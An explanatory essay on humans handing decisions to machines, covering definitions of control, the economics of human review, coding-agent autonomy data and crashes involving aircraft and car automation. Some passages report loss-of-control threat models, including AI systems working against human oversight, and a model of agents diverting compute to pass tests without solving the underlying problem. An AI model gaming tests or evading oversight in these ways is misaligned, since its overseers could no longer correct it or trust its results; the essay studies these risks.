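# Humans handing direct control to machines: the problems so far and whether they will grow

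## What it means to hand over control

Handing over control means having a machine make decisions that a person used to make. For example, a shopkeeper who prices by hand considers what the stock cost, what competitors charge, and what regular customers will accept, then sets each price. A seller on an online marketplace can instead write a rule, such as "stay one percent below the cheapest rival, but never below cost plus five percent", and have a program apply it to ten thousand items around the clock. Like the shopkeeper, the seller wants a profitable shop, but the seller no longer sees most prices before customers do and probably couldn't give the current price of any particular item.

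Flying, share trading, driving, welfare administration and programming have all changed in a similar way. The change in programming is recent and comes from AI agents, which are AI systems that use software tools to carry out many steps towards a goal without instruction at each step. The seller in the example has either lost control or gained some, depending on what "control" means, and writers on AI use the word in several incompatible ways.

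### Control as setting and reaching goals

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them, provided the result is not a foregone conclusion. By this definition, nobody controls the sunrise, because it happens regardless of what people want, and a lottery winner doesn't control the lottery, because nobody can win it reliably without cheating. Much of the writing on AI risk instead treats control as the ability to constrain what the machine does.

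Reaching a goal takes a system, such as a thermostat or a workforce, that runs a loop. The system senses the relevant part of the world, decides what to do, acts, and senses again to detect what its action changed. The shopkeeper with the labels ran this loop in person. On the marketplace, the program runs it, and the seller runs a slower loop around the program, checking the month's takings and adjusting the program's rule.

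Chin and colleagues give four requirements for being in control, one of which is the ability to set goals and revise them when circumstances change. For example, a tourist stuck in traffic on the way to the airport can try another road to avoid missing the flight. If that fails, the tourist can book a later flight to save the holiday, then abandon the trip if the weather at the destination turns dangerous. Each time, the tourist gives up a smaller goal to protect a larger one.

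The loop also has to work. If a bus company uses data from its timetable app to decide which routes to cut, it will miss many elderly passengers, who tend not to use the app. Its decisions will then be bad even if its calculations are correct.

Control also requires capacity, which the cybernetician W. Ross Ashby called "requisite variety": the system needs a wide enough range of responses to handle the conditions it meets. A heater that keeps an office comfortable in a normal winter may be too small for a blizzard. A powerful heater will also fail if its thermostat takes one reading a year, or if someone has capped its output to save fuel. Capacity therefore depends on what the system will actually do, which may be much less than what it could do. Likewise, a supervisor who has an override button but no time to press it lacks the capacity to intervene.

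Finally, the goals of the parts have to serve the goal of the whole. Suppose a delivery company pays its drivers a bonus for each parcel they deliver, and counts a parcel as delivered when the driver scans its barcode at the address. A dishonest driver can scan the barcode and keep the parcel, in which case the driver has full control instead of the company.

Control always belongs to someone and is over something in particular. Chin and colleagues write this as a function *f*(*g*, *s*), which takes a goal *g* and a system *s* and returns yes or no. A person is in control of *g* if the function returns yes for at least one system available to them. The answer can differ between a goal and its sub-goals. For example, a shopkeeper might have control over keeping the shop profitable but not over the price of one kettle at three in the afternoon.

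One weakness of the definition is that it leaves the meaning of "plausible" and "reliably" to the context and to whoever sets the goal. People who reduce their goals to whatever a machine delivers would therefore seem to stay in control for ever. Chin and colleagues can reply that smaller goals must serve larger ones, and that someone whose daily aims have drifted away from their deeper ones has lost control at the upper level. That reply is good as long as the deeper aims stay the same, but if they drift too, there is nothing left to measure the loss against.

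### Four degrees of handover

A machine can advise, act after approval, act while watched, or act alone. In the shop, a program that advises suggests a price, and the seller decides what to charge. A program that acts after approval prepares the day's price changes and waits for the seller to approve them. If it acts while watched, the changes take effect immediately, and the seller follows them on a screen and can freeze them. If it acts alone, the seller learns of the changes afterwards from the accounts.

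Human control over machines is usually described in terms of a loop. A human is *in the loop* if they must approve an action before it happens, and *on the loop* if the machine acts by itself while they watch and can step in. *Out of the loop* means that nobody can step in before the action takes effect. According to *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026), the phrase "human in the loop" has several origins: in aviation the human was there to prevent harm, in the debate on autonomous weapons to authorise consequential acts, and in machine learning to supply training data.

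Engineers were grading levels of automation long before AI agents existed. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces the practice to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for operating undersea equipment remotely. In a well-known later version, the computer at level five carries out its suggestion if the human approves, and at level six it goes ahead unless the human vetoes it within a limited time. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, argue that moving from approval to veto is a change of kind. If the person is distracted, overworked or out of the room, the computer waits at level five but goes ahead at level six.

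Requiring a person's approval does not guarantee that they exercise judgement, however. Someone who clicks "approve" on every item is still in the loop, because the process would stop without the click, but they oversee nothing. Baum and Laux think a well-prepared watcher who can stop the system may protect people better, and they apply the point to European law. The EU's data protection regulation restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing", and its wording might allow a perfunctory click to satisfy it. The EU's AI Act sets a harder test by requiring that people be able to oversee high-risk systems effectively. Every arrangement has drawbacks. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes approval of each decision as the strongest form of oversight but also the slowest, and prone to become rubber-stamping as the volume grows. Watching depends on vigilance,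 which fades, and people who review only the overall results discover harm to individuals late.

One machine can combine several degrees of human control. Baum and Laux imagine a car that asks the driver before it changes lanes, picks its own route unless the driver objects, and brakes in an emergency faster than any driver could intervene. People can influence the braking only beforehand, through settings such as the distance at which it triggers, and few drivers would want to have to approve it first. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026), a study of recruiting, treats a lack of reaction time, expertise or local knowledge as a reason to take people out of the loop altogether.

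AI agents fit the scheme less neatly. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) ranks them by the user's role, which may be operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. The label "approver" can mislead, because most of the agent's actions at that level go ahead without approval. The agent works by itself and turns to the user only when it fails, reaches a risky step or needs a permission. The coding agent Devin is one of the paper's examples. An observer can only read activity logs and use an emergency off switch. A patient user could approve every action in a long task, but this would use up most of the time the agent was supposed to save. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* slightly overstates the problem by calling such approval impossible by construction.

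The stakes of handing over control depend partly on whether the machine's actions can be undone, not only on how much control it has. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) treats delegation as a transfer of authority and responsibility as well as work, and lists autonomy, monitoring and reversibility separately. An agent that only drafts an email can do little damage, even with nobody watching. If it is also allowed to send the email or delete a database, its mistakes may be impossible to undo.

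Nearly all the practitioners interviewed for *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026) described the human in the loop as today's default, and many expected to move people onto the loop as confidence grows. One, talking about the energy industry, hoped to "incrementally release the human". These expectations are better evidence of what people in the field intend than of what will happen.

### Less direct control, more control over results

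A person has *direct control* when they take or approve each individual decision or action. Giving it up can leave them with more control in Chin and colleagues' sense. A pilot who engages the autopilot stops making the constant small corrections that keep an aircraft at its altitude and heading. The autopilot makes them without tiring, so the pilot can pay more attention to weather, fuel and other traffic, and can more reliably achieve the main goal of arriving safely. Similarly, a shepherd with a dog can move a whole flock without directing each sheep. The philosopher Ezio Di Nucci uses the term "control paradox" for the idea that people may have to give up control of some smaller goals to keep control of the larger one.

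People can lose a skill and still be better off on balance. Few people can now light a fire by rubbing sticks together, but with matches they are better at lighting fires than their ancestors were, as long as they can get matches. Similarly, the autopilot is a gain only if the pilot can tell when it has stopped working and can fly without it.

Not everyone would accept that a handover can be harmless. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy holds that fully delegating decisions to AI means losing control, because the system then pursues its own goals and no longer follows human commands or intentions. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) builds on his account and defines loss of control as the point at which developers can no longer reliably predict or steer a system's behaviour. The disagreement with Chin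 and colleagues is narrower than it looks. An autopilot holds an altitude that the pilot chose. If a machine chose the destination too, the pilot would no longer be setting the goals, and Chin and colleagues would also call that a loss of control.

The hard cases are in between, such as a pricing rule whose author has left the company or an agent that splits a task into sub-tasks nobody reads. A useful question in these cases is whether anyone would notice bad results in time and still be able to change the instructions.

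### Losing control of a system, and losing influence over society

"Loss of control" also covers two different problems. In an *operational loss of control*, the people responsible for a particular system cannot correct or stop it in time. In what researchers call *gradual disempowerment*, people across a society slowly lose influence over the economy, culture and the state as machines replace them in those areas.

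*The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) found no common definition of loss of control in the technical literature and proposed three grades. As Uuk and colleagues summarise them, a "deviation" does little harm and is easy to interrupt, a "bounded" loss of control does severe harm that people can still interrupt, and a "strict" loss is both severe and lasting. *The Loss of Control Playbook* does not count deviations as loss of control, though it allows that some may be early warnings of something worse. Uuk and colleagues also distinguish active from passive loss of control, following the International AI Safety Report. In the active form, an AI system works against human oversight. In the passive form, people delegate important decisions, under competitive pressure or out of trust, until the decisions are too complex or opaque for anyone to oversee. A long series of sensible handovers could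 therefore lead to passive loss of control even if no AI system resists oversight.

Small losses of control could add up to a large one, but they don't have to. If one of a delivery company's trucks crashes, the company sends another, but if an earthquake stops most of its trucks, it can no longer deliver. The result depends on how many losses occur together and on what is held in reserve. So anyone who argues from a malfunctioning program to a society that has lost control needs further premises, for instance that many machines will fail at the same time for the same reason (a *correlated failure*), or that nobody will be left who can do the work without them. A society could also lose control without any of the small losses. Every pricing program and benefits system might do exactly what its owner wants while fewer and fewer people have any influence over the outcome.

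Public debate often confuses giving AI a specific task with letting it govern. In November 2026 the news site Axios reported that many people inside the AI company Anthropic thought humanity should cede some decisions to superintelligent systems. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied in a post that NDTV Profit's *Dario Amodei Calls 'Human Free Will' Claims About AI 'Absurd'* reproduces in full. He called handing governance to AI "a terrible idea" and distinguished it from having AI drive a car or write software from start to finish, about which he had mixed views. Anthropic sells automation of specific tasks and has an interest in keeping it separate from governance, but the distinction is sound. It is not absolute, though. One of Amodei's own examples, building the next generation of AI systems, is a specific task, but he warned that AI doing it too autonomously might improve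 faster than people can control.

### Where the handovers have happened

In six activities machines now commonly take the decisions below. Individual systems differ, and the degrees of handover are only typical.

| Activity | Decision handed over | Typical degree | Human role that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flying | Corrections that hold altitude, heading and speed | Acts while watched | Pilots choose the targets, monitor, and take over when needed |
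| Trading | Timing, size and price of each order | Acts while watched, but too fast for anyone to check single orders | Traders set strategies and limits, and can halt the program |
| Pricing | The price of each item and when to change it | Acts alone within set limits | Sellers write the rule and review the results |
| Benefits | Which claimants to flag as high-risk | Advises, or acts with little review | Officials examine flagged cases and hear appeals |
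| Taxis | Steering, braking and choice of route | Acts alone, with help on request | Passengers choose the destination; remote staff assist the car |
| Programming | Which files to change and which commands to run | Acts alone between approvals | Programmers state the task, approve risky steps and review the code |

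## Why people and firms hand over control

Handing a decision to a machine usually saves money, time or effort, and the saving is largest when nobody checks the machine's work. A firm that automates a decision therefore has to choose whether to pay a person to review the results.

### When checking pays

Review is worthwhile when it prevents more loss than it costs. It prevents a loss only if the machine makes an error and the reviewer notices, so the condition is:

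*error rate × share of errors caught × loss per error > cost of review*

Suppose a company screens rental applicants for landlords, and its program sometimes rejects a qualified applicant by mistake. The company must pay the applicant $500 in compensation for each mistake. A clerk can review a decision for $2 and catches 80% of the mistakes. At an error rate of 1%, each review prevents an average loss of $4 (0.01 × 0.8 × $500), which is twice its cost. Review breaks even at an error rate of 0.5%. Below that, it costs more than it saves, and the company has a good reason to stop reviewing decisions.

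Ending human review can increase the number of people harmed even while each decision becomes safer. With 10,000 applications a year and a 1% error rate, the program makes 100 errors, of which the clerks catch 80 and miss 20. Now suppose a better program cuts the error rate to 0.1%, the company drops review, and its lower prices attract 1,000,000 applications. The program makes 1,000 errors and nobody catches them. Each applicant's risk of a wrongful rejection falls from 0.2% to 0.1%, but the number of wrongful rejections rises from 20 to 1,000. Reviewing every application would cost $2 million and prevent only $400,000 of losses. The change may still not be worse overall, because other firms might have screened the extra 990,000 applicants less accurately.

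The calculation depends on the error rate, and a company that stops reviewing decisions no longer learns what that rate is. Random checks are a cheap remedy. Reviewing 2,000 of the million applications would cost $4,000 and turn up one or two errors if the rate were 0.1%, but about eight if it were 0.5%. But averages are a poor guide if one rare error could ruin the firm or one fault could spoil thousands of decisions in an afternoon.

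### When the loss falls on someone else

So far the company has paid for all its mistakes. Suppose instead that rejected applicants can't claim compensation. They bear $450 of each loss themselves, in lost deposits and nights in hotels, and the company bears only $50, in complaints. The company now gains from review only if the error rate exceeds 5% ($2 ÷ (0.8 × $50)), ten times the earlier threshold. At any error rate between 0.5% and 5%, review would save more than it costs, but the company would lose money by paying for it. With an error rate of 1%, the average costs per decision are:

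| | With review | Without review |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of review | $2.00 | $0.00 |
| Loss to the company | $0.10 | $0.50 |
| Loss to applicants | $0.90 | $4.50 |
| Total for the company | $2.10 | $0.50 |
| Total for everyone | $3.00 | $5.00 |

The same gap can arise inside a firm, between the employer and the employee who does the checking. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models a worker who chooses how often to delegate a task to an AI system and how hard to check the result. The worker's gain from checking has the same form as the condition above, except that a worker who finds an error must redo the task and may get it wrong again. In the paper's example, turning a failure into a success is worth 14 units to the worker and 26 to the institution, so the worker checks less than the institution would like.

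In this model, the worker's payoff changes linearly with the share of work delegated, so the best choice is almost always to delegate everything or nothing. A tiny change in the worker's ability or the AI's quality can therefore switch the best choice from doing the work by hand to delegating it, with or without checks. A better AI system can even leave the institution worse off, because some workers respond by no longer checking its output. Huang and colleagues derive these results without assuming that anyone is lazy or trusts the machine too much. The mathematics can't establish how often real workplaces are near such a tipping point.

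### Formal and real authority

A firm can keep a person in charge on paper while someone or something else makes the decisions. The standard account of how this happens, *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997), predates modern AI. It distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. In its model, a superior and a subordinate choose among projects that look identical until someone investigates them. The superior has probability *E* of learning what the projects are worth, and the subordinate has probability *e*.

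A superior who has learned the facts picks the project she likes best. If only her subordinate has learned them, she does best to accept the subordinate's proposal, because choosing blindly could leave her with a much worse project. The subordinate then has real authority. This happens in (1 − *E*) × *e* of cases, where *E* is the superior's chance of learning the facts and *e* is the subordinate's. For example, if a manager learns the facts in 10% of cases and her subordinate does in 90%, the manager has formal authority over every case but gives up real authority in 81% of them.

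Overload and urgency both lower *E*. Aghion and Tirole mention the outside members of a thesis jury, who usually have to accept the thesis if they get involved only once it is finished. Such rubber-stamping is rational as long as the two parties want roughly the same thing. It does harm when their aims diverge, because the superior then approves many projects she would have rejected had she known more.

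The subordinate can be a machine. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026) applies the distinction to AI systems that support managers' decisions: a system that proposes the options and frames the trade-offs can acquire real authority even if managers still sign off. For instance, a manager who receives three candidates from a hiring program can choose freely among the three but has no say over the hundreds the program left out.

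### Leaving authority with a person to keep them working

Aghion and Tirole also saw an advantage in giving authority away, because subordinates who know that nobody will overrule them put more effort into finding good projects. This incentive also matters for people who work beside software. *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Athey, Bryan and Gans, 2020) adapts the model to an employer who must give the final say either to an employee or to an AI system. The system finds the employer's best option with probability *E* and without effort. The employee finds the options with probability *e*, and raising *e* takes effort. Whoever lacks the final say can still make a recommendation.

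If the system has the final say, the employee's work matters only when the system has found nothing. An employee with the final say can always use what they find. In both cases the employee works harder until a little more effort costs as much as it brings in. If *g*′(*e*) is the cost of that extra effort, the two stopping points are:

- system decides: *g*′(*e*) = (1 − *E*)*b*
- employee decides: *g*′(*e*) = (1 − *βE*)*b*

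Here *b* is what the employee gains from their own favourite option, and *β* is the fraction of *b* they still get from the employer's favourite. Since *β* is at most 1, the employee works at least as hard when they have the final say. In both cases the employee makes less effort when the system succeeds more often, a danger Athey and colleagues describe as people "falling asleep at the wheel".

For example, let effort cost *e*²/2, let *b* be 1 and *β* be 0.5, and suppose that the employer earns 80% of the best possible profit when the employee's favourite option is chosen. If the system succeeds half the time, the employee finds the options 75% of the time with the final say and 50% without it. The employer then earns 72.5% of the best possible profit if the employee has the final say and 70% if the system does. Once the system succeeds more than two-thirds of the time, the employer earns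 more by letting the system decide.

The example also shows why an employer might turn down a better machine. Without any system, the employee here would put in full effort and the employer would earn 80%. A system with the final say has to succeed 75% of the time to match that. So an employer may sensibly prefer a less reliable system, or even one whose recommendations the employees dislike, which Athey and colleagues call "antagonistic AI". In an article for Stanford's business school, Miller (2020) reports Athey's example of managers who favour applicants like themselves. These managers might read every application more carefully if an unbiased program kept recommending other people, but they might also do so only to argue for their own favourites, which would defeat the purpose.

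These conclusions depend on how strongly an employee's effort responds to having authority, and the model contains no data on that. The model also assumes that when the system succeeds, it chooses what the employer wants. The case for leaving a person in charge weakens as systems improve, because the employer would give a near-perfect system the final say regardless of the effect on the employee's motivation.

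### Competitive pressure

Even a firm that wants to keep its reviewers may be unable to afford them. In the table above, review costs the screening company an extra $1.60 per decision. A rival that skips review can cut its price by nearly that much and take the careful firm's customers, even though review would save everyone combined $2 per decision. Every firm might prefer that all of them review, but none gains by being the only one. Hila (2026), in *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma*, describes a similar problem among individual users of AI, a prisoner's dilemma in which delegation that suits each person can lower the standards of knowledge they all rely on. Hila argues that shared norms and institutions can prevent this by holding users to common commitments.

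In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) expect the pressure to hand over control to grow. The cost of automating a task falls with the price of computing, while the cost of checking it depends on scarce human time and experience. In their model, a firm sets its checking budget by weighing the cost of checks against the share of any harm it will have to pay for. As that share approaches zero, the budget shrinks to the minimum. Firms that deploy more AI agents have more to lose, and so more reason to check, but only if they are liable for the harm.

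Market prices may also restrain AI agents somewhat. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (Pinter, 2026) models firms whose AI agents divert computing capacity from useful work to an unauthorised task, such as passing a test without solving the problem behind it. Owners keep their formal authority but can't reverse what an agent has already done. As agents divert more capacity, firms want fewer workers and wages fall, which makes the remaining useful work more profitable. Profit is part of the agents' objective, so they divert less than they otherwise would. However, diversion also raises the risk of a loss that hits all firms at once, and each investor assumes that their own choices don't affect that risk.

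The restraint depends on the assumption that agents place some value on their owner's profit. Pinter also finds that people are not necessarily better off when every firm spends more on checks, because wages rise and cancel part of the benefit. A small coordinated shift of money from AI capacity to checking can make them better off. To gauge the size of the problem, Pinter asked leading AI models for plausible values, and their central answers implied little diversion for now. This is weak evidence because the models were estimating the behaviour of systems like themselves.

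Competition doesn't always force a handover. If the law makes the screening company pay the full $500 per mistake, review lowers its cost per decision from $5 to $3, so a firm that reviews decisions can undercut one that doesn't. A rule that every firm must review has a similar effect, provided that reviewers actually check the decisions. Some customers also want a person. Catalini and colleagues argue that clients will go on paying doctors and structural engineers to take responsibility for a result even when a machine produces it, and that audiences will pay for live theatre because a person performs it. Tomašev and colleagues point out that in high-consequence work, rigorous monitoring can cost so much that using a human is cheaper.

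So competition pushes hardest where machines are cheap, checks are expensive and somebody else pays for the errors.

### What users of coding agents do

Programming is a good place to watch people make these choices, because programmers can test a machine's work by running it. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) gives the most detailed figures, on the use of the company's coding agent, Claude Code. At the time, the agent asked users to approve each action by default, but they could switch to automatic approval. People with fewer than 50 sessions approved everything automatically in about 20% of their sessions, while those with around 750 did so in over 40%.

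Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. A turn is the stretch of work between the agent starting and stopping. Anthropic concludes that people move from approving each action to watching and stepping in. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* points out that even experienced users leave more than 90% of turns alone. That could mean that the agent rarely needs correcting or that people rarely check its work.

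The 99.9th percentile of turn length also rose, from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026, then fell somewhat. The typical turn remained short, at about 45 seconds. Anthropic's own staff intervened 5.4 times per session in August 2025 and 3.3 times in December, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. This suggests that intervening less did not worsen their results, although Anthropic's staff are unusual users and the company used Claude to judge the successes.

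These figures can't show that experience makes people hand over more control. Those who reached 750 sessions may have been more trusting from the start, while people who disliked the agent gave up. The default setting pushed newcomers towards approving each action, and experienced users may interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks. Turn length is also a rough measure of autonomy, since a faster model finishes the same job sooner. Most importantly, the figures leave out mistakes that users failed to notice, so they don't show whether people stepped in when it mattered. They also cover only one company's customers, who were mostly doing work that is unusually easy to check.

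Anthropic's later study, *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), covers about 400,000 sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. Users made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build, but only 20% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change. People who knew their subject well handed over more at a time, with an expert's instruction setting off about 12 actions and a novice's about five. Experts also succeeded more often. This fits the idea that people can give up direct control and still reach their goals, at least if they know enough to judge the result.

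By August 2026, Anthropic was handing the approval step itself to a machine. Its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that, unless the user had chosen another setting, new sessions on most individual and team plans would use an automated check that blocks risky actions. A quarter of interactive sessions already began with permission checks bypassed, and users approved 97% of the requests they did see. Anthropic attributes that approval rate partly to habit.

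Anthropic showed 1,053 paid testers a clearly dangerous command in the middle of a coding session. The testers caught it 13.6% of the time, and the automated check caught it 89% of the time. If the reviewer in the screening example caught only 13.6% of errors, the threshold for worthwhile review would rise from 0.5% to about 2.9%. People may do better on their own projects, where they have code to lose, and Anthropic was making the case for its own product. Even so, the gap is large enough to undermine the assumption that a human approver is the safer choice. But Catalini and colleagues warn that an AI system that checks a similar one is likely to share its blind spots.

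### Which tasks people would delegate

Outside programming, the evidence is mostly about what people say they want. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 289 US adults about 45 tasks in nine areas of life. Each person rated one task from each area, from 0 (none) to 4 (the entire task), by how much of it they would want an AI system to do if it could do all of it. Travel scored highest at 2.40, just ahead of communication at 2.37, and mental health and emotional support scored lowest at 1.51. Respondents wanted to hand over the entire task in 15.0% of answers and none of it in 16.0%.

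Participants trusted human workers and human-AI teams about equally, and trusted both more than an AI agent alone. Trust in the agent was the strongest predictor of how much they would delegate. Expected savings had a smaller positive effect, and people who feared that automation would make life less fulfilling wanted less automation. Privacy worries made no measurable difference once the analysis accounted for the other factors.

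Wheeler and colleagues conclude that people often favour "bounded autonomy", in which the AI does much of the work and a person makes the final decision. One respondent wanted an agent to find appointment times but ask before booking. But respondents explicitly asked for this kind of review or veto in only 8.8% of the written answers, while they asked the AI to carry out a task itself in 48.0%. The respondents were also friendlier to AI than most Americans. All had used it and 62% viewed it favourably, whereas half of US adults in a 2025 Pew survey were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life.

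People who had already used AI for a task wanted to hand over more of it, as the experienced programmers did. A single survey can't show whether using AI makes people more willing to hand over work or whether the people who are already willing try it first.

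## People supervising machines that rarely fail: aircraft, cars and weapons

When people hand a task to a machine, somebody usually has to supervise it. Airline pilots, drivers of partly automated cars and missile battery crews all spend some of their time doing this. Parts of the job get harder as the machine gets better, even though it looks easier than the job it replaced.

### Bainbridge's ironies

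In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why, mostly with process industries in mind. She argued that a designer who thinks human operators are unreliable automates as much as possible and leaves them the tasks the designer couldn't work out how to automate. Those tasks are mostly monitoring the automatic system and taking over when it fails, and people are badly placed to do either.

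Studies of vigilance have shown that even highly motivated people cannot watch a display on which little happens for more than about half an hour. An alarm can alert them to problems, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm breaks. Making operators keep a log doesn't help much, because people can write down numbers without taking them in. And if a firm installed a computer because it decides faster and weighs more factors than a person can, the operator can't follow its decisions as it makes them and can only judge whether they look acceptable.

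Taking over requires manual skill, which fades without practice, and knowledge of what the process is doing at that moment. Researchers now call this knowledge *situation awareness*, which means noticing the relevant facts, understanding them and anticipating what comes next. Bainbridge noted that manual operators might arrive fifteen to thirty minutes early to get a feel for the plant before they took control, but an operator responding to a sudden alarm has no such time. Automation can also hide a developing fault by compensating for it until it no longer can. The operator then has to take over in an abnormal situation, which requires more skill and less distraction than usual. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training, because people rarely have to intervene in them.

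Bainbridge also considered remedies. A process that can be stopped cheaply should shut itself down when a fault occurs. An aircraft can't stop in flight, so pilots need well-drilled responses that give them time to think, although they can't rehearse unforeseen faults in a simulator. Failures that unfold within seconds need a reliable automatic response. If engineers can't provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, she thought they shouldn't build the process.

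Her paper doesn't measure how often any of this happens, and some of the experiments she cites found benefits from automation. In one, an autopilot made control worse in a simple task but better in a busy cockpit simulator. In another, pilots using an autopilot planned less when conditions outside were abnormal but more when the aircraft itself had an emergency, perhaps because the autopilot freed them to think. So automation doesn't always reduce awareness, and much depends on what people do with the attention it frees.

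### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009 an Air France Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. Searchers recovered the flight recorders two years later, and France's accident investigators, the BEA, used them to reconstruct the flight's last minutes in their *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012).

| Time (UTC) | Event |
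|---|---|
| About 2:02 | The captain leaves the cockpit to rest, and two co-pilots remain. |
| 2:10:05 | The autopilot disconnects, followed by the automatic thrust, probably because ice crystals have blocked the probes that measure airspeed. One co-pilot takes the controls. |
| 2:10:16 | The other co-pilot says they have lost the speeds. The pilot flying raises the nose to 11 degrees within ten seconds, and the aircraft climbs. |
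| 2:10:36 | The left-hand speed display becomes valid again after 29 seconds. |
| 2:10:51 | The stall warning starts to sound continuously. The pilot flying applies full thrust and keeps raising the nose. |
| About 2:11:42 | The captain returns. The aircraft is falling at about 10,000 feet a minute. |
| 2:14:28 | The aircraft hits the sea. |

A wing stalls when it meets the air at too steep an angle and loses lift, and the pilot has to lower the nose to recover. The A330's computers normally stop pilots from reaching that angle. When the speed readings disagreed, the computers switched to a mode without this protection.

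The stall warning's design made the situation harder to understand. Below a measured speed of 60 knots, the computers treated the readings of the wing's angle as invalid, which silenced the warning while the aircraft was deep in the stall. When the pilot lowered the nose, the readings became valid and the warning sounded again, even though lowering the nose was the right thing to do.

The crew were still paying attention. They had turned 12 degrees to the left, probably to avoid weather on the radar, and had told the cabin crew to expect turbulence. They failed when they had to take over. Neither co-pilot had been trained to handle unreliable airspeed or fly by hand at high altitude, and no message clearly indicated that the speed readings disagreed. The BEA thinks they never understood that they were in a stall.

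The industry had assumed that any crew would keep the aircraft steady, diagnose the fault quickly and find the right procedure. Bainbridge had criticised that kind of assumption, arguing that operators are trained to follow instructions but also have to handle the cases that procedures can't cover. According to the BEA, crews had repeatedly failed to apply the procedure for lost airspeed before the crash, and nobody had identified the pattern and corrected it. Airbus and Air France had already decided to replace the probes, and had modified the first aircraft two days before the crash. Airlines later strengthened pilot training and replaced the sensors on similar fleets, according to MercoPress' *Air France and Airbus found guilty of manslaughter over 2009 Rio-Paris crash* (2026).

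### The Boeing 737 MAX

The automation on flight 447 disconnected and left the pilots to fly, whereas on the Boeing 737 MAX it intervened when it should have done nothing. The MAX's larger engines, mounted in a new position, affected its stability in some conditions, so Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the nose down without a command from the pilots. MCAS relied on one of the two sensors that measure the angle between the wing and the airflow.

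On 29 October 2018 a faulty sensor triggered MCAS more than 20 times on Lion Air flight 610 while the pilots struggled to keep the nose up. The crash killed all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019 the same sequence killed 157 people on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302.

Boeing relied on pilots to counter any MCAS malfunction but had not told them the system existed. US guidance assumes that pilots respond to such a fault within four seconds. According to the House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report*, which the committee's Democratic staff wrote in 2020, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator in 2012 and called the result catastrophic. Boeing did not tell the regulator or the airlines about this. An alert meant to warn crews when the two sensors disagreed did not work on most of the fleet.

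The Lion Air aircraft had the same fault the day before the crash. On that flight a third pilot, travelling as a passenger in the cockpit, recognised the problem and told the crew to cut power to the system moving the nose, and they landed safely. This fits Bainbridge's view that diagnosis takes spare attention, which the two pilots at the controls didn't have. The captain did not record in the maintenance log that they had cut the power, so the next crew never learned of it.

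Indonesia's investigators listed nine factors that contributed to the crash. Besides design, these included poor handling of the emergency by the crew, whose weaknesses had already appeared in training. *Lion Air Flight 610* (Molloy, 2019) quotes one investigator as saying the crash would not have happened if any of the nine had been absent.

The two disasters called for different remedies. Better training could have helped the crew of flight 447, but pilots can't train for a system they have never heard of. The 737 MAX also took a long time to fix. The US regulator grounded it only after the second crash, and then kept it grounded for more than 18 months.

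### Cars that need a driver to watch them

A driver has far less time to take over than the crew of flight 447, who had more than four minutes. On 18 March 2018 an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road at night. An operator sat behind the wheel to supervise the automated driving system. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated the crash and reported its findings in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

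The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, but the software kept changing its classification of her and never predicted her path correctly. According to Fortune (2019), Uber's design had not allowed for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. The operator was looking down towards her phone, according to Bus & Motorcoach News's report on the investigation. She had been driving for about 19 minutes, less than the half-hour limit in the vigilance studies. Uber later told investigators that its revised software would have braked more than four seconds before the original impact. That may be true, but the revision would have fixed only this failure, and an operator with almost nothing to do would still have had to catch the next one.

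Keeping a driver's eyes on the road isn't enough either. *Why it's hard for humans to have the final say over AI*, a Financial Times column that appeared in The Straits Times, describes an experiment at Volvo Cars in which some people let a partly automated car drive straight into an object. In the published study, by Trent Victor and colleagues in 2018, 21 of 76 drivers (almost 30%) crashed while looking at the object. The researchers had explained the car's limits beforehand, and reminders had kept the drivers' hands on the wheel, but those who crashed apparently expected the car to deal with the obstacle. They were on a test track, where they may also have assumed that nobody would let them get hurt, so the figure may not carry over to public roads.

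Tesla's Autopilot is the best-known system of this type. It steers and controls speed, but the driver must supervise it throughout. In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million US cars to add stronger warnings for inattentive drivers. In April 2024 the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, closed its investigation of Autopilot and opened another into whether the recall had gone far enough. The first investigation had identified at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable misuse by drivers appeared to play a part. NHTSA thought Autopilot's checks on attention were too weak for the freedom the system gave drivers. In October 2025 it began a separate investigation into Tesla's more capable system, Full Self-Driving, after reports of cars running red lights and breaking other traffic laws.

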